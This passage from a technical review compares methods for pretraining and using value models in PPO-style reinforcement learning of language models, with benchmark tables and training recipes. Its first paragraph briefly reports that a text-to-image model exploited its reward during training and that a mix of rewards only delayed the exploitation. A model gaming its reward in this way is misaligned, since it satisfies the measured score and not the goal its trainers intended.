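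To counter the exploitation, they trained on several rewards at once, including one based on human preferences. This gave richer scenes and delayed the exploitation but didn't prevent it in long runs, so they still recommend stopping early. It also slowed progress on the original target. After the same number of iterations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.50 on GenEval when trained on three rewards, compared with 0.64 when trained on GenEval alone.

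## How much pretraining is enough, and on which responses?

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of duration most directly. They saved the value model after 50, 100 and 150 steps of value pretraining on competition mathematics, started PPO from each checkpoint, and compared the policies after 100 PPO steps.

| Test | 50 pretraining steps | 100 pretraining steps | 150 pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
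| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, best of 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

Increasing pretraining from 50 steps to 100 improved all four scores. Another 50 steps lowered the score for single AIME attempts by five points but changed the other scores by no more than 0.3. Yuan and colleagues recommend 100 steps and suspect that the value model overfits beyond that.

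The evidence that 50 steps is too few is stronger than the evidence that 150 is too many. Yuan and colleagues report one run per setting, and scores vary between identical runs. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran the same method three times with an 8-billion-parameter policy, and the scores on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 2.3 points. The five-point drop in the run with the longest pretraining is larger than that, but it comes from a different model. It was also measured at only one point in training, so that run may have caught up later.

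Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses throughout, so any overfitting was probably to the problems, since past AIME exams supply a limited number of them. The value model could also have fitted the initial policy so closely that it adapted slowly once PPO began. A test on new prompts would not detect this slow adaptation.

### Counting responses instead of steps

Responses are a better unit than steps for comparing studies, because the number of responses per step varies. A step covers 1,024 responses in Shan and colleagues' pretraining and apparently 512 in one of the runs by Shen and colleagues.

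| Study | Policy | Responses for value pretraining | How the value model used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, initial policy only | 35B | 65,536 | Two passes |
| Shan and colleagues, conventional value model | 8B | 204,800 | New responses at each of 200 steps |
| Shen and colleagues, several policies | 35B | 327,680 | Two passes |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 4B | 577,140 after balancing | Two passes |
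| Shen and colleagues, comparison of model sizes | 35B | 1.13 million | Two passes |

The largest amount of pretraining is 17 times the smallest. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the amount they used. Shan and colleagues tried 100 and 200 steps while also tuning the learning rate, and chose 100 for value models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and 200 for those of 4 billion or more. Since 200 steps was the most they tried, the larger models might have benefited from more.

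Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, make the strongest claim for scale. They call a much larger pretraining set essential because the value model's cold start was a major bottleneck. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix software and to solve mathematics problems with Python. Their method, SAO, depends heavily on the value model because it samples only one response per prompt and has no others to compare it with. But they publish neither the size of the pretraining set nor a run with a smaller one, so a trainer can't work out from their results how much data to collect.

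Instead of choosing the amount of pretraining in advance, a trainer can stop when the error on held-out data stops falling, as Shan and colleagues do. To measure that error, they cut one response to each of 1,024 problems at many points, which gave 14,190 unfinished responses, and had the frozen policy complete each one 16 times. The average outcome of the 16 completions estimates the unfinished response's true value. Error measured against these averages is a far better signal than the training loss, which includes chance variation between individual responses, but it required about 227,000 completions, more than the number of responses used for pretraining. A few hundred unfinished responses, as in Wu and colleagues' diagnostic test, would be enough for a rougher check.

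Shan and colleagues estimate that value pretraining accounts for 14% of the computation in a 200-step run of VC-PPO. This estimate includes training the value model but not generating the responses it is trained on. At the rates they use elsewhere, including generation would raise the share to about 18%.

### Whose responses to train on

Yuan et al., Wu et al. and Shan et al. sampled responses from the policy that PPO would start from. Shen et al. argue that this policy's responses aren't varied enough. In the 35-billion-parameter model they use for their main tests of pretraining, only 5.0% of initial responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 policy updates. A value model trained on the initial responses therefore has few examples of long, correct responses, although the policy will produce many of them later in PPO.

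Their remedy is to pool responses from policies of different strengths, taken from several stages of earlier experiments. The difficulty is that a value belongs to one policy. When several policies contribute data, regression on their returns converges to

V_mix(s) = Σ_k w_k(s) · V_k(s),

where V_k(s) is the value of prefix s under policy k, and w_k(s) is the share of the training examples at s that came from policy k.

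Suppose half of the 24,000-token prefixes come from Shen and colleagues' initial policy and half from the later one, and the value model can't distinguish the two groups. With scores of 1 and −1, the true average value is −0.90 for the initial policy and 0.24 for the later one, so a value model trained on both would predict −0.33 for each. Its predictions would be 0.57 too high at the start of PPO and, without further training, 0.57 too low once the policy reached the later one. A value model trained only on prefixes from the initial policy would start at the right level but end up 1.14 too low.

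A response may reveal which policy wrote it, for example through its style or the way it checks its work. The value model can then learn different values for different policies, and its predictions may rise as the policy being trained starts to write like the stronger policies. Shen and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

Their choice of λ also limits the bias that value model errors can cause. They set the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × T), where T is the response length, so about half of the final score's weight reaches the first token, however long the response is. *VAPO* uses 0.05 instead of 1.5, so almost none of the weight reaches the first token.

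Shen and colleagues pretrained one value model on responses from several policies and another on responses from the initial policy alone, then ran PPO-style training with each from the same starting policy. The value model pretrained on several policies' responses had lower value loss and higher explained variance early on. After 1,600 policy updates, the policy trained with it averaged 80.78 on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.86 for the policy trained with the other value model.

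The comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the pooled set had five times as many responses as the initial-policy set (327,680 versus 65,536) and almost ten times as many tokens (7.08 billion versus 0.74 billion). Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not systematically measure how much results vary between training runs, so a difference of 0.92 points could be chance.

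The pooled value model predicted returns better even at the start of training, when the policy is still almost identical to the initial one. With enough data, a value model fitted to the initial policy alone should have predicted those returns at least as well, which suggests that 65,536 responses were too few. A run with 327,680 responses from the initial policy alone would show how much the other policies contribute.

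Wu and colleagues' balancing of right and wrong answers deals with scarce outcomes differently. Repeating wrong answers adds no new examples, but it makes the rarer outcome count for more in the loss, and it shifts the predictions in a known way. If each wrong response counts k times, a true success rate p becomes

q = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

For a policy that is right 80% of the time, k is 4, so a true success rate of 0.9 becomes 0.69 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A trainer could reverse this shift exactly with p = kq / (1 − q + kq), but could not correct for pooling policies this way, because the shares w_k(s) are unknown and differ from prefix to prefix.

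The choice of prompts matters too. Shan and colleagues pretrained a conventional value model on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on others. Its mean squared error was 0.067 on new problems from the same source and 0.131 on MATH-500, an easier set. The error was 0.052 on the 2024 AIME, where the policy solved no more than 30% of the problems even after reinforcement learning. Most true values there were probably close to zero and easy to predict, so the lower error doesn't mean that the predictions were more useful.

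### What a strong general model can't know

Shan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated value poorly when asked, without the policy's returns, how likely an unfinished solution was to succeed. They gave it problems with partial solutions by an 8-billion-parameter policy and asked for a score from 0 to 10, which they divided by 10 to get a probability.

| Model making the prediction | Error without information about the policy | Error with it |
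|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Untrained 8B model | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| 8B model trained to imitate GPT-5's reasoning | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| The same 8B model, then trained on the policy's returns | 0.058 | 0.051 |

GPT-5 received the policy's size, its recent average reward and an instruction to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution. This reduced GPT-5's error by about a fifth, but the error was still more than twice that of the small model trained on returns. GPT-5 may be able to identify a solution that is correct so far, but it lacks information about how often this policy will make a mistake in the remaining steps. A more capable model may not solve this problem, because it would lack the same information.

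The small model in the table is a generative critic, part of a method that Shan and colleagues call GenAC. It writes out its reasoning before giving a score, whereas a conventional value model outputs a number directly. Its pretraining has two stages. It first imitates reasoning that GPT-5 wrote for 12,800 partial solutions. Then, with the policy frozen, it learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

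1 − (r − v)²,

where r is the observed outcome, 1 or 0, and v is its prediction. The expected reward is highest when v equals the policy's success rate, so this stage has the same goal as ordinary value pretraining. It took 100 steps, or 102,400 responses. Without the imitation stage, the error ended at 0.056 instead of 0.051, so most of the accuracy came from the policy's returns.

These results support including the policy's own returns in the pretraining data, but they don't show that adding returns from other policies is harmful. GPT-5 had no returns to learn from, whereas Shen and colleagues' pooled value model was trained on hundreds of thousands from related policies.

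The generative critic also produced a slightly better policy, which averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 PPO steps, compared with 50.4% to 51.2% in three runs with a conventional pretrained value model. Shan and colleagues report only one run with the generative critic, and each of its steps took about twice as much computation.

### Why a conventional value model can stop improving

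A value model can stop improving well before its predictions are accurate. Shan and colleagues' conventional value model had a mean squared error of 0.067, measured against estimated true values, so the figure doesn't include the loss floor. At most 0.016 of it comes from using only 16 continuations to estimate each true value. The typical error in the predicted chance of success was therefore about 0.23 to 0.26.

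Shan and colleagues trained conventional value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of the same frozen policy, and all sizes ended with similar errors. They attribute this to the fact that a conventional value model has to produce its number in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values almost certainly require a longer chain of computation. Generative critics avoid this restriction by writing out intermediate reasoning, and they did improve with size.

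This explanation is probably incomplete, because the final error also varied sharply across ten random seeds at every model size. The seed does not affect which functions a network can represent, so this variation suggests that optimisation is also a problem.

Shen and colleagues compared value models with 35 and 397 billion parameters and found that the larger one had a lower and steadier loss. But each value model learned from a different policy. If the larger policy's results were more predictable, its value model's lowest achievable loss would have been lower regardless of the model's size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

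### How the value head dominates the gradient

Shen and colleagues found that in the first 10 updates of pretraining, the value head accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm, although it had only 2,048 of the model's 35 billion parameters. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient across all parameters.

The imbalance follows from the form of the head. For a prediction v = w · h, a return R and the loss ½(v − R)², let e = v − R be the error. The gradients are

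∇_w = e · h for the head's weights, and

∇_h = e · w for the internal state, which carries the error back into the rest of the network.

The gradient for the head's weights, w, is |h| / |w| times as long as the gradient that enters the network through h. If the 2,048 entries of h are each about 1 in size, |h| is about 45. Shen and colleagues initialise the head's weights at random with a standard deviation of 1/(H + 1), where H is 2,048, so |w| is about 0.022 and the ratio is about 2,000. The layers below change the gradient's size as it passes back through them, so this calculation doesn't give the head's exact share, but it explains why the head dominates.

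Shen and colleagues tested four initialisations. Their loss includes a factor of ½ and each score is 1 or −1, so a model that always predicts 0 has a loss of 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the head's initial weights | Loss, first 20 updates | Loss, last 20 updates | Average gradient norm, first 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 17.5 |
| 1/(H + 1), about 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 4.3 |
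| 0.1/(H + 1) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 5.8 |

When the head's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the value model began by doing worse than a constant zero. Under the same assumption about h, its initial predictions would be random numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the recommended setting. Smaller initial weights help because the value model starts close to zero and doesn't have to unlearn arbitrary predictions, although by the formula above they increase the imbalance between the head and the network.

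Even a head that starts at exactly zero works. Because w is zero, the rest of the network receives no gradient on the first update, but that update makes w nonzero, so the rest of the network starts learning on the second. By the end of pretraining, the four losses differed by only 0.03, so the choice of initialisation matters most when pretraining is short.

The imbalance can also interfere with gradient clipping, a common safeguard against very large updates. If the gradient norm exceeds a threshold, clipping shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, so a large gradient in the head also shrinks the much smaller gradients in the rest of the network. The norm averaged 14.4 early in one of Shen and colleagues' tests. At that norm, a threshold of 1 would shrink every gradient to about 7% of its size.

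Raising the gradient-clipping threshold from 1 to 10 cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 at both thresholds and without clipping. This is possibly because optimisers in the Adam family, which are standard for language models, divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If clipping shrinks nearly every gradient by a similar factor, this division largely cancels the effect. The higher threshold is a reasonable precaution because it still limits extreme gradients, but these tests don't show that it produces a better value model. Shen and colleagues measured the effects of initialisation and clipping on the value loss, not on the policies trained afterwards.

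Hou and colleagues trace large gradients to a different part of the network, the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In their pilot runs, the value model's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the instability came from these layers. The expert layers, which process each position separately, remained fairly stable, so they froze the value model's attention layers and trained the expert layers.

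With the value model's attention frozen, the policy scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME and 74.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems. With the whole value model trainable, the policy scored 90.6% and 74.5%. The AIME difference is two problems out of 30 and the BeyondAIME difference is negligible, so the evidence that freezing attention improves the policy is mixed. The value model's gradients were clearly smaller and smoother with attention frozen.

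The two explanations are compatible. Shen and colleagues froze the attention layers before measuring the head's share of the gradient, so they could not have detected instability in attention. They also looked at the first updates of pretraining, whereas Hou and colleagues looked at the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Keeping the value model accurate once the policy moves

The pretrained value model starts to go out of date with the first policy update. Shen and colleagues and Hou and colleagues use nearly the same settings to keep it current:

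| Setting | Policy | Value model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 2 |
| λ | 1 − 1/(1.5 × response length) | 1 |

The higher learning rate and the extra pass let the value model change several times faster than the policy, an idea from older theory on actor-critic methods. If the value model learns fast enough, the policy is almost fixed by comparison, so the conditions of pretraining still approximately hold. Setting λ to 1 helps by keeping the value model's own predictions, which partly reflect earlier policies, out of its targets.

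Hou and colleagues tested the extra pass separately. With one value update per batch instead of two, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME. Explained variance was clearly lower after about 400 steps. Neither group reports a similar test of the learning rate. Wu and colleagues also use a ratio of five, but Yuan and colleagues use two.

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the value model pretrained only on the initial policy's responses started behind the one pretrained on pooled responses, but the gap narrowed as both trained on new responses. Good pretraining data therefore matters most early in PPO, when a poor value model can do the most damage.

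Even a value model that keeps up with the policy leaves much of the variation in returns unexplained. Near the end of Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter runs, explained variance was 0.67 with one response per prompt and 0.37 with groups of eight. The group runs discarded every prompt whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. Those outcomes are the easiest to predict, so discarding them probably caused much of the difference. Explained variance is therefore comparable only between runs that select prompts in the same way.

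The value model may also have to adapt to changes in the reward. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which another language model judged the quality and style of each response, and the preferred style changed twice during training. Rewards recovered faster with a learned value model than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards given under the old preference. The writing task is closer to RLHF than their mathematics experiments, but its rewards were only 0 or 1. Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to RLHF without tools, to smaller models or to shorter responses.

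### A practical checklist

Nearly all of these findings come from reasoning tasks with a verifier, so for ordinary RLHF they are starting points to test:

1. Sample responses from the policy that PPO will start from, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Add responses from stronger related policies if they are available and the initial policy rarely succeeds at length.
2. Plan for roughly 100 steps or a few hundred thousand responses, and save several checkpoints along the way.
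3. Choose the checkpoint by its error on held-out prompts. If possible, run a short stretch of PPO from two or three candidates.
4. Start the value head at or near zero. A standard deviation of 1/(H + 1) worked best in the one direct test.
5. Log the gradient norms of the head and the rest of the network separately. If clipping affects nearly every update, raise the value model's threshold.
6. If the gradients remain unstable, try freezing the attention layers.
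7. During PPO, give the value model a higher learning rate than the policy, two passes over each batch and targets with λ = 1.

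## Can the step be replaced or avoided?

Value pretraining is one way to keep an untrained critic's errors from distorting policy updates. Other options are to remove the critic, limit its effect on the policy until it predicts well, or train it while the policy learns from a different signal. A more radical option is to train the value model once and freeze it throughout reinforcement learning.

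### Averaging over several responses

PPO compares each outcome with a baseline, but the baseline doesn't have to come from a neural network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples K responses to the same prompt and uses their mean score. If R_i is the score of response i, R̄ is the group's mean and σ is its standard deviation, every token in response i has the advantage

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ.

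REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response only with the others in its group, and doesn't divide by σ:

A_i = R_i − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j.

Suppose a reward model gives four responses to a prompt the scores 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so the GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71. The RLOO advantages are 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. Both methods compute their baseline from these scores, so it suits the prompt from the first update and there is no value model to pretrain.

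When the reward comes from a learned model, dividing by σ can amplify noise. If the four scores were 2.02, 2.00, 1.99 and 1.99, GRPO would give the same advantages as before, although differences that small may be noise in the reward model. RLOO's advantages would be a hundred times smaller than before.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested RLOO in RLHF with learned reward models. They treat the whole response as a single action (the bandit view). They argue that a fine-tuned policy concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are less noisy than those of a randomly initialised policy, and that reducing the noise further isn't worth the bias a critic can introduce. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that RLOO builds on, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their datasets and base models, and RLOO also beat PPO on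 all of them.

Part of their evidence comes from PPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on dialogue. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. This supports relying less on the critic's later predictions, but it doesn't show that a critic is useless, because the run at λ = 1 still had a learned baseline. A better-fitted critic might also have reduced the drop in reward at lower λ.

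The main drawback of using a group baseline instead of a value model is that it doesn't assign credit to single tokens. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and one response contains a key step that raises its chance of success to 0.95. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the group baseline stays near 0.5 for every token after that step. Those tokens get an advantage of about 0.5 if the answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, so their mean squared advantage is 0.25. A perfect value model would predict 0.95 for them, which would reduce the mean square to about 0.05. Both methods give the correct update on average, but the group baseline makes it noisier and gives the key step no more credit than the tokens around it.

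Larger groups don't solve this problem. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that, at a success rate of 0.5, going from 8 responses to 16 reduces the standard error of the baseline only from 0.19 to 0.13. With a fixed batch size, doubling the group size also halves the number of different prompts. A more precise average still applies only to the prompt and doesn't account for what happens later in the response.

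Group methods also waste some responses when a verifier gives the score. If the policy solves a prompt 95% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will be entirely correct, so every advantage in them is zero. Training on a group must also wait for its slowest response, which can take a long time when lengths vary widely. And neither formula works with one response per prompt. The usual substitute is the average score of the whole batch, which penalizes failures on hard prompts as much as failures on easy ones.

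### What a critic adds on long reasoning

Shen and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping a critic. They pretrained the value model, then compared their S3AC method with critic-free methods on reasoning tasks with a verifier. Each score below is an average over several benchmarks, which differ between models, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Policy | Responses per prompt | With a critic | Best critic-free method |
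|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 1 | 80.9 | 70.4 |
| 35B | 8 | 80.5 | 76.4 |
| 397B | 8 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 31.4 | 29.5 |

The gap is largest for the 35-billion-parameter policy with one response per prompt, where the critic both provides a baseline for the prompt and assigns credit to individual tokens. Both critic-free methods improved at first and then declined. One began to produce long, increasingly random text, and the other began to produce shorter responses. The table uses the best checkpoint from each 35-billion-parameter run, so it understates the final gap between the runs.

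The critic's advantage estimates explain only part of the gap, because most of the S3AC runs also selected prompts of medium difficulty. The critic helps with this selection by predicting a prompt's success rate before the policy generates any responses. The trainer combines that prediction with past outcomes, giving it the same weight as three earlier attempts. In separate tests at 35 billion parameters, prompt selection raised the score from 79.0 to 80.5 with groups of responses and from 74.4 to 76.9 with single responses. Without it, the lead over the group-based method would probably be closer to 2.6 points than 4.1. The 397-billion-parameter run led by 2.2 points without prompt selection.

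The critic also adds training time. S3AC took 27–40% more wall time per policy update than the group-based method, so that method could have made 27–40% more updates in the same time. Whether the extra updates would have closed the gap is unknown. More updates would hardly have helped the critic-free runs with single responses, which were already getting worse.

These results don't contradict those of Ahmadian and colleagues. At 35 billion parameters, S3AC's responses averaged more than 20,000 tokens, so a lot could change between the prompt and the answer. A critic has less to track in a short dialogue response.

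### Using the critic only when it predicts well

A trainer who hasn't pretrained the critic can start with the mean reward of a group of responses as the baseline, then use the critic once it is accurate enough. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of responses for each prompt and computes the explained variance of the critic's predictions within the group. It uses the critic as the baseline if the explained variance is positive and the group mean otherwise.

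The reason for a threshold of zero is simple. Let B be the variance of the true values, E the variance of the critic's errors, and N the variance due to luck in how responses end. At λ = 1, the advantages have a variance of N + E with the critic as baseline and N + B with a constant. The explained variance is therefore

EV = 1 − (N + E) / (N + B) = (B − E) / (B + N),

which is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. From this, Pan and colleagues derive a guarantee that switching never gives more variance than the better of the two baselines.

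The guarantee has limits in practice. A trainer has to estimate explained variance from a few responses, so the estimate can have the wrong sign. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so the rule could select a critic whose baseline is far worse than the group mean. The rule can also introduce a little bias because it uses the returns of the same responses it is then applied to.

Choosing only one baseline also discards useful information. Suppose B is 0.04 and E is 0.06, so explained variance is negative and the rule selects the group mean. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the true values, a baseline that weights the critic by w and the group mean by 1 − w has error variance (1 − w)²B + w²E. This is smallest at w = B / (B + E) = 0.4, where it is 0.024, well below that of either baseline alone.

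The trainer can estimate the weight in such a mixture from existing data by regressing observed returns on the critic's predictions. Under the same assumption, the slope converges to B / (B + E), so the trainer doesn't need to know the true values. Pan and colleagues consider this kind of mixture but say that nobody can compute the weight, because B and E depend on those values.

Venkatraman and colleagues use this kind of regression in TETHER. For token t of response i, their baseline is

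b_{i,t} = (1 − ρ) · b_i^LOO + ρ · V(s_{i,t}),

where b_i^LOO is the mean score of the other responses in the group. The weight ρ starts at 0, which gives RLOO. After each batch, the trainer finds the ρ that would have predicted the returns best and moves the working value 5% of the way towards it. The new weight applies only from the next batch, so no response influences its own baseline through ρ. If every batch favoured 0.8, ρ would reach about 0.51 after 20 updates.

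### How well switching and mixing work

Pan and colleagues tested their rule on two grid puzzles, online shopping, and competition mathematics, using policies with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores are the best validation success rates, in per cent.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
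| Mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

The Sokoban result is striking, but the evaluation sets contain only 32 prompts each, with 16 attempts per prompt. On mathematics, the lead over GRPO is equivalent to solving little more than one extra problem.

Their diagnostic runs are more relevant to pretraining. In ordinary PPO on Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, and the policy learned slowly and erratically. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before the first policy update made learning faster and steadier on both puzzles. Replacing the critic with the group mean for the first 25 or 50 steps also helped. Both changes protect the policy from the critic's early errors, which suggests that they can partly substitute for each other. The main results don't include PPO with a warmed-up critic, so they can't show whether switching is better than pretraining.

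Venkatraman and colleagues pretrained the critic for only 20 steps, and it was still poor when policy training began. They trained 4-billion-parameter policies, with two or three random seeds per task. The value baseline did better than the group mean on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. It did slightly worse on CodeIO, where the policy predicts the inputs or outputs of programs, and clearly worse on Sudoku.

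TETHER beat the value baseline on all of these tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym, about matched it on CodeIO and still trailed it on Sudoku. It also beat both baselines on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems.

A critic that starts poorly can still be useful. On Reasoning Gym, CodeIO and Sudoku, a value model given extra information, such as the completed Sudoku grid, outperformed the group mean after the same 20 steps of pretraining. This suggests that the critic's inaccuracy was the problem on Sudoku, and that a trainer can improve accuracy without pretraining for longer. However, every method with a critic used extra hardware that the group-mean runs didn't need.

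### Letting the policy learn while the critic warms up

In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from SAO, the single-response method of Hou and colleagues. SAO's pretrained value model isn't public, so they built LiSAO, a version without value pretraining, and compared it with GRPO. LiSAO's value model started as a copy of the policy's network with a value head, and trained alone for only ten steps. The 4-billion-parameter policies solved competition mathematics either in text alone or with a Python interpreter.

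| Average AIME accuracy, GRPO minus LiSAO | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | +9.9 points | +1.7 points |
| With Python | +6.0 points | −1.4 points |

Bai and colleagues attribute the early gap to the cold critic. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on the text-only task and −5 with Python, so its predictions were far worse than predicting a constant. Explained variance reached zero after about 30 and 36 steps, respectively. With Python, the timing fits their explanation well, since LiSAO was behind from the start and caught up as explained variance rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

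The text-only runs fit less well, because LiSAO's training accuracy began to fall behind only after about 50 steps, when explained variance was already positive. Zero may be too low a bar here. Bai and colleagues measure explained variance against a single constant for the whole batch, whereas GRPO has a separate baseline for each prompt. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, recognising the prompt's difficulty was enough for an explained variance of 0.64. A critic that scores 0.1 is better than a constant but far worse than the group mean. So the critic may have caused the gap even after it stopped being cold in the usual sense. A run with a pretrained critic could test this.

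Their remedy, Li²SAO, begins with eight responses per prompt. The policy learns from group-relative advantages, as in GRPO, while the critic learns to predict each response's score minus the group mean. If two of the eight responses are correct, the targets are 0.75 for those two and −0.25 for the others. Subtracting the mean forces the critic to learn differences between responses, because it can't reduce its loss by recognising easy prompts. Training leaves out tokens before the point where a response diverges from those with a different outcome, and a second loss trains the critic to rank correct responses above incorrect ones.

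The switch to single responses is permanent. To trigger it, the critic must have an explained variance above 0.2 on these centred scores and correctly rank more than 65% of the pairs with different outcomes. Both figures are smoothed averages and must stay above their thresholds for ten consecutive steps. The switch can't happen before step 60, and it happens at step 150 if the critic hasn't passed by then.

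The test measures only part of what the critic needs to do next. It uses predictions at the last token, where a response is easiest to judge, so a critic could pass without being accurate at earlier tokens. The critic also has to learn a new scale. During the group stage, its best prediction at any prompt is 0, but after the switch the correct value is the prompt's success rate, so the critic must learn how hard each prompt is while the policy already depends on its predictions.

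Even so, Li²SAO scored highest at step 500. It averaged 67.0% on the text-only task, compared with 63.6% for GRPO and 61.9% for LiSAO. With Python, it scored 64.6%, compared with 61.8% for GRPO and 63.2% for LiSAO. On the text-only task, Li²SAO was already 7.4 points ahead of GRPO at step 100. Both methods had used the same kind of advantage for at least 60 of those steps, so the critic can explain only the part of the lead that arose after the switch. Chance or other differences between the two recipes may account for some of the early lead. The results show that a group stage is better than using a cold critic, but not how it compares with full value pretraining.

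### Pretraining a value model and never updating it

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRETRAIN VALUE, NOT REWARD*, instead make pretraining the value model's only training. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), is for ordinary RLHF with human preferences or scores derived from them. They train a "global value model" on existing responses from several language models, then freeze it. The frozen model estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after choosing token a, and the policy update uses this estimate directly as the advantage. No reward model scores the policy's new responses.

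Huang and colleagues argue that training a critic during PPO adds no information about human preferences, because the critic learns from the reward model, which is itself trained on a fixed preference dataset. They therefore suggest learning values directly from that dataset.

The argument is right about preferences, but a value also depends on the policy. A critic trained during PPO learns from the policy's new responses how the policy currently tends to complete a partial response. A fixed preference dataset can't contain that information.

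Their formal proof doesn't close this gap because it assumes the point in question, that a frozen value model stays accurate as the policy changes. Specifically, it assumes that the frozen model and the one derived from the reward model are both within a small error of the current policy's true values. The two models' estimates must then be close to each other, so they give similar policy updates.

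Suppose a policy can answer a question with method A, which earns an average score of 0.6, or method B, which earns 0.4 because the policy often makes mistakes near the end. Training on the later steps gradually raises B's average to 0.9. DVPO's frozen value model still values B at 0.4, so it keeps steering the policy towards A. In PPO at λ = 1, even an outdated critic wouldn't cause this error on average, because the observed returns would reflect B's improvement. DVPO doesn't use new returns, so it can't correct the error this way.

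Huang and colleagues propose handling changing policies by giving the value model a sample of the policy's other answers, so that it can infer how capable the policy is. But the training examples they describe contain only a prompt, a response and a score, and they later call the model "policy-agnostic". If the value model doesn't use information about the policy, it can learn only an average over the models that generated the dataset.

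A frozen model can still be good enough when the policy changes little. Huang and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens and used a KL penalty, and the value of a nearly finished response hardly depends on the policy. Their results are good on two benchmarks in which a language model judges responses:

| Starting model | Arena-Hard, PPO | Arena-Hard, DVPO | AlpacaEval 2, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, DVPO |
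|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 19.4 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 36.3 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 42.6 |

For the 8-billion-parameter base model, DVPO also reduced memory per GPU from 79 to 60 gigabytes and time per step from 70 to 48 seconds. The paper's listed PPO settings don't include value pretraining, so DVPO's lead might be smaller against a PPO run that had it.

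Huang and colleagues also report that the frozen model picked the better of two responses 68.1% of the time on held-out data, compared with 60.6% for the critic from a finished PPO run. This test compares existing responses and doesn't measure how well either model predicts the current policy's returns. Checking whether the frozen model goes out of date would require comparing its predictions with new returns at several stages of training. They acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail if the policy changes a lot, and suggest refreshing the model periodically.

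### Which conditions favour each choice

RLOO is a sensible first choice for ordinary RLHF when responses are short and take little compute to generate. The reward model rarely gives tied scores, so most groups provide a learning signal, and training without a critic saves memory and compute. GRPO suits similar conditions, but dividing by the reward standard deviation is risky if small differences in the reward model's scores are unreliable.

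The case for a pretrained value model is stronger when responses run to many thousands of tokens, or when each attempt takes so many resources that only one per prompt is practical. It is stronger still if several training runs will start from the same policy and share the value model.

If a trainer already samples groups and has the hardware for a critic, TETHER's mixture carries little risk, because it starts from the group baseline and gives the critic weight only as its predictions improve. Li²SAO's group stage makes more sense when the trainer eventually wants to sample one response per prompt, has no pretrained value model, and has enough compute to sample groups for the first 60 to 150 steps.

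DVPO suits short RLHF runs where memory is limited, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the preference data comes from models similar to the policy. It is poorly suited to long reasoning, where training can greatly change how often the policy succeeds after a promising start.
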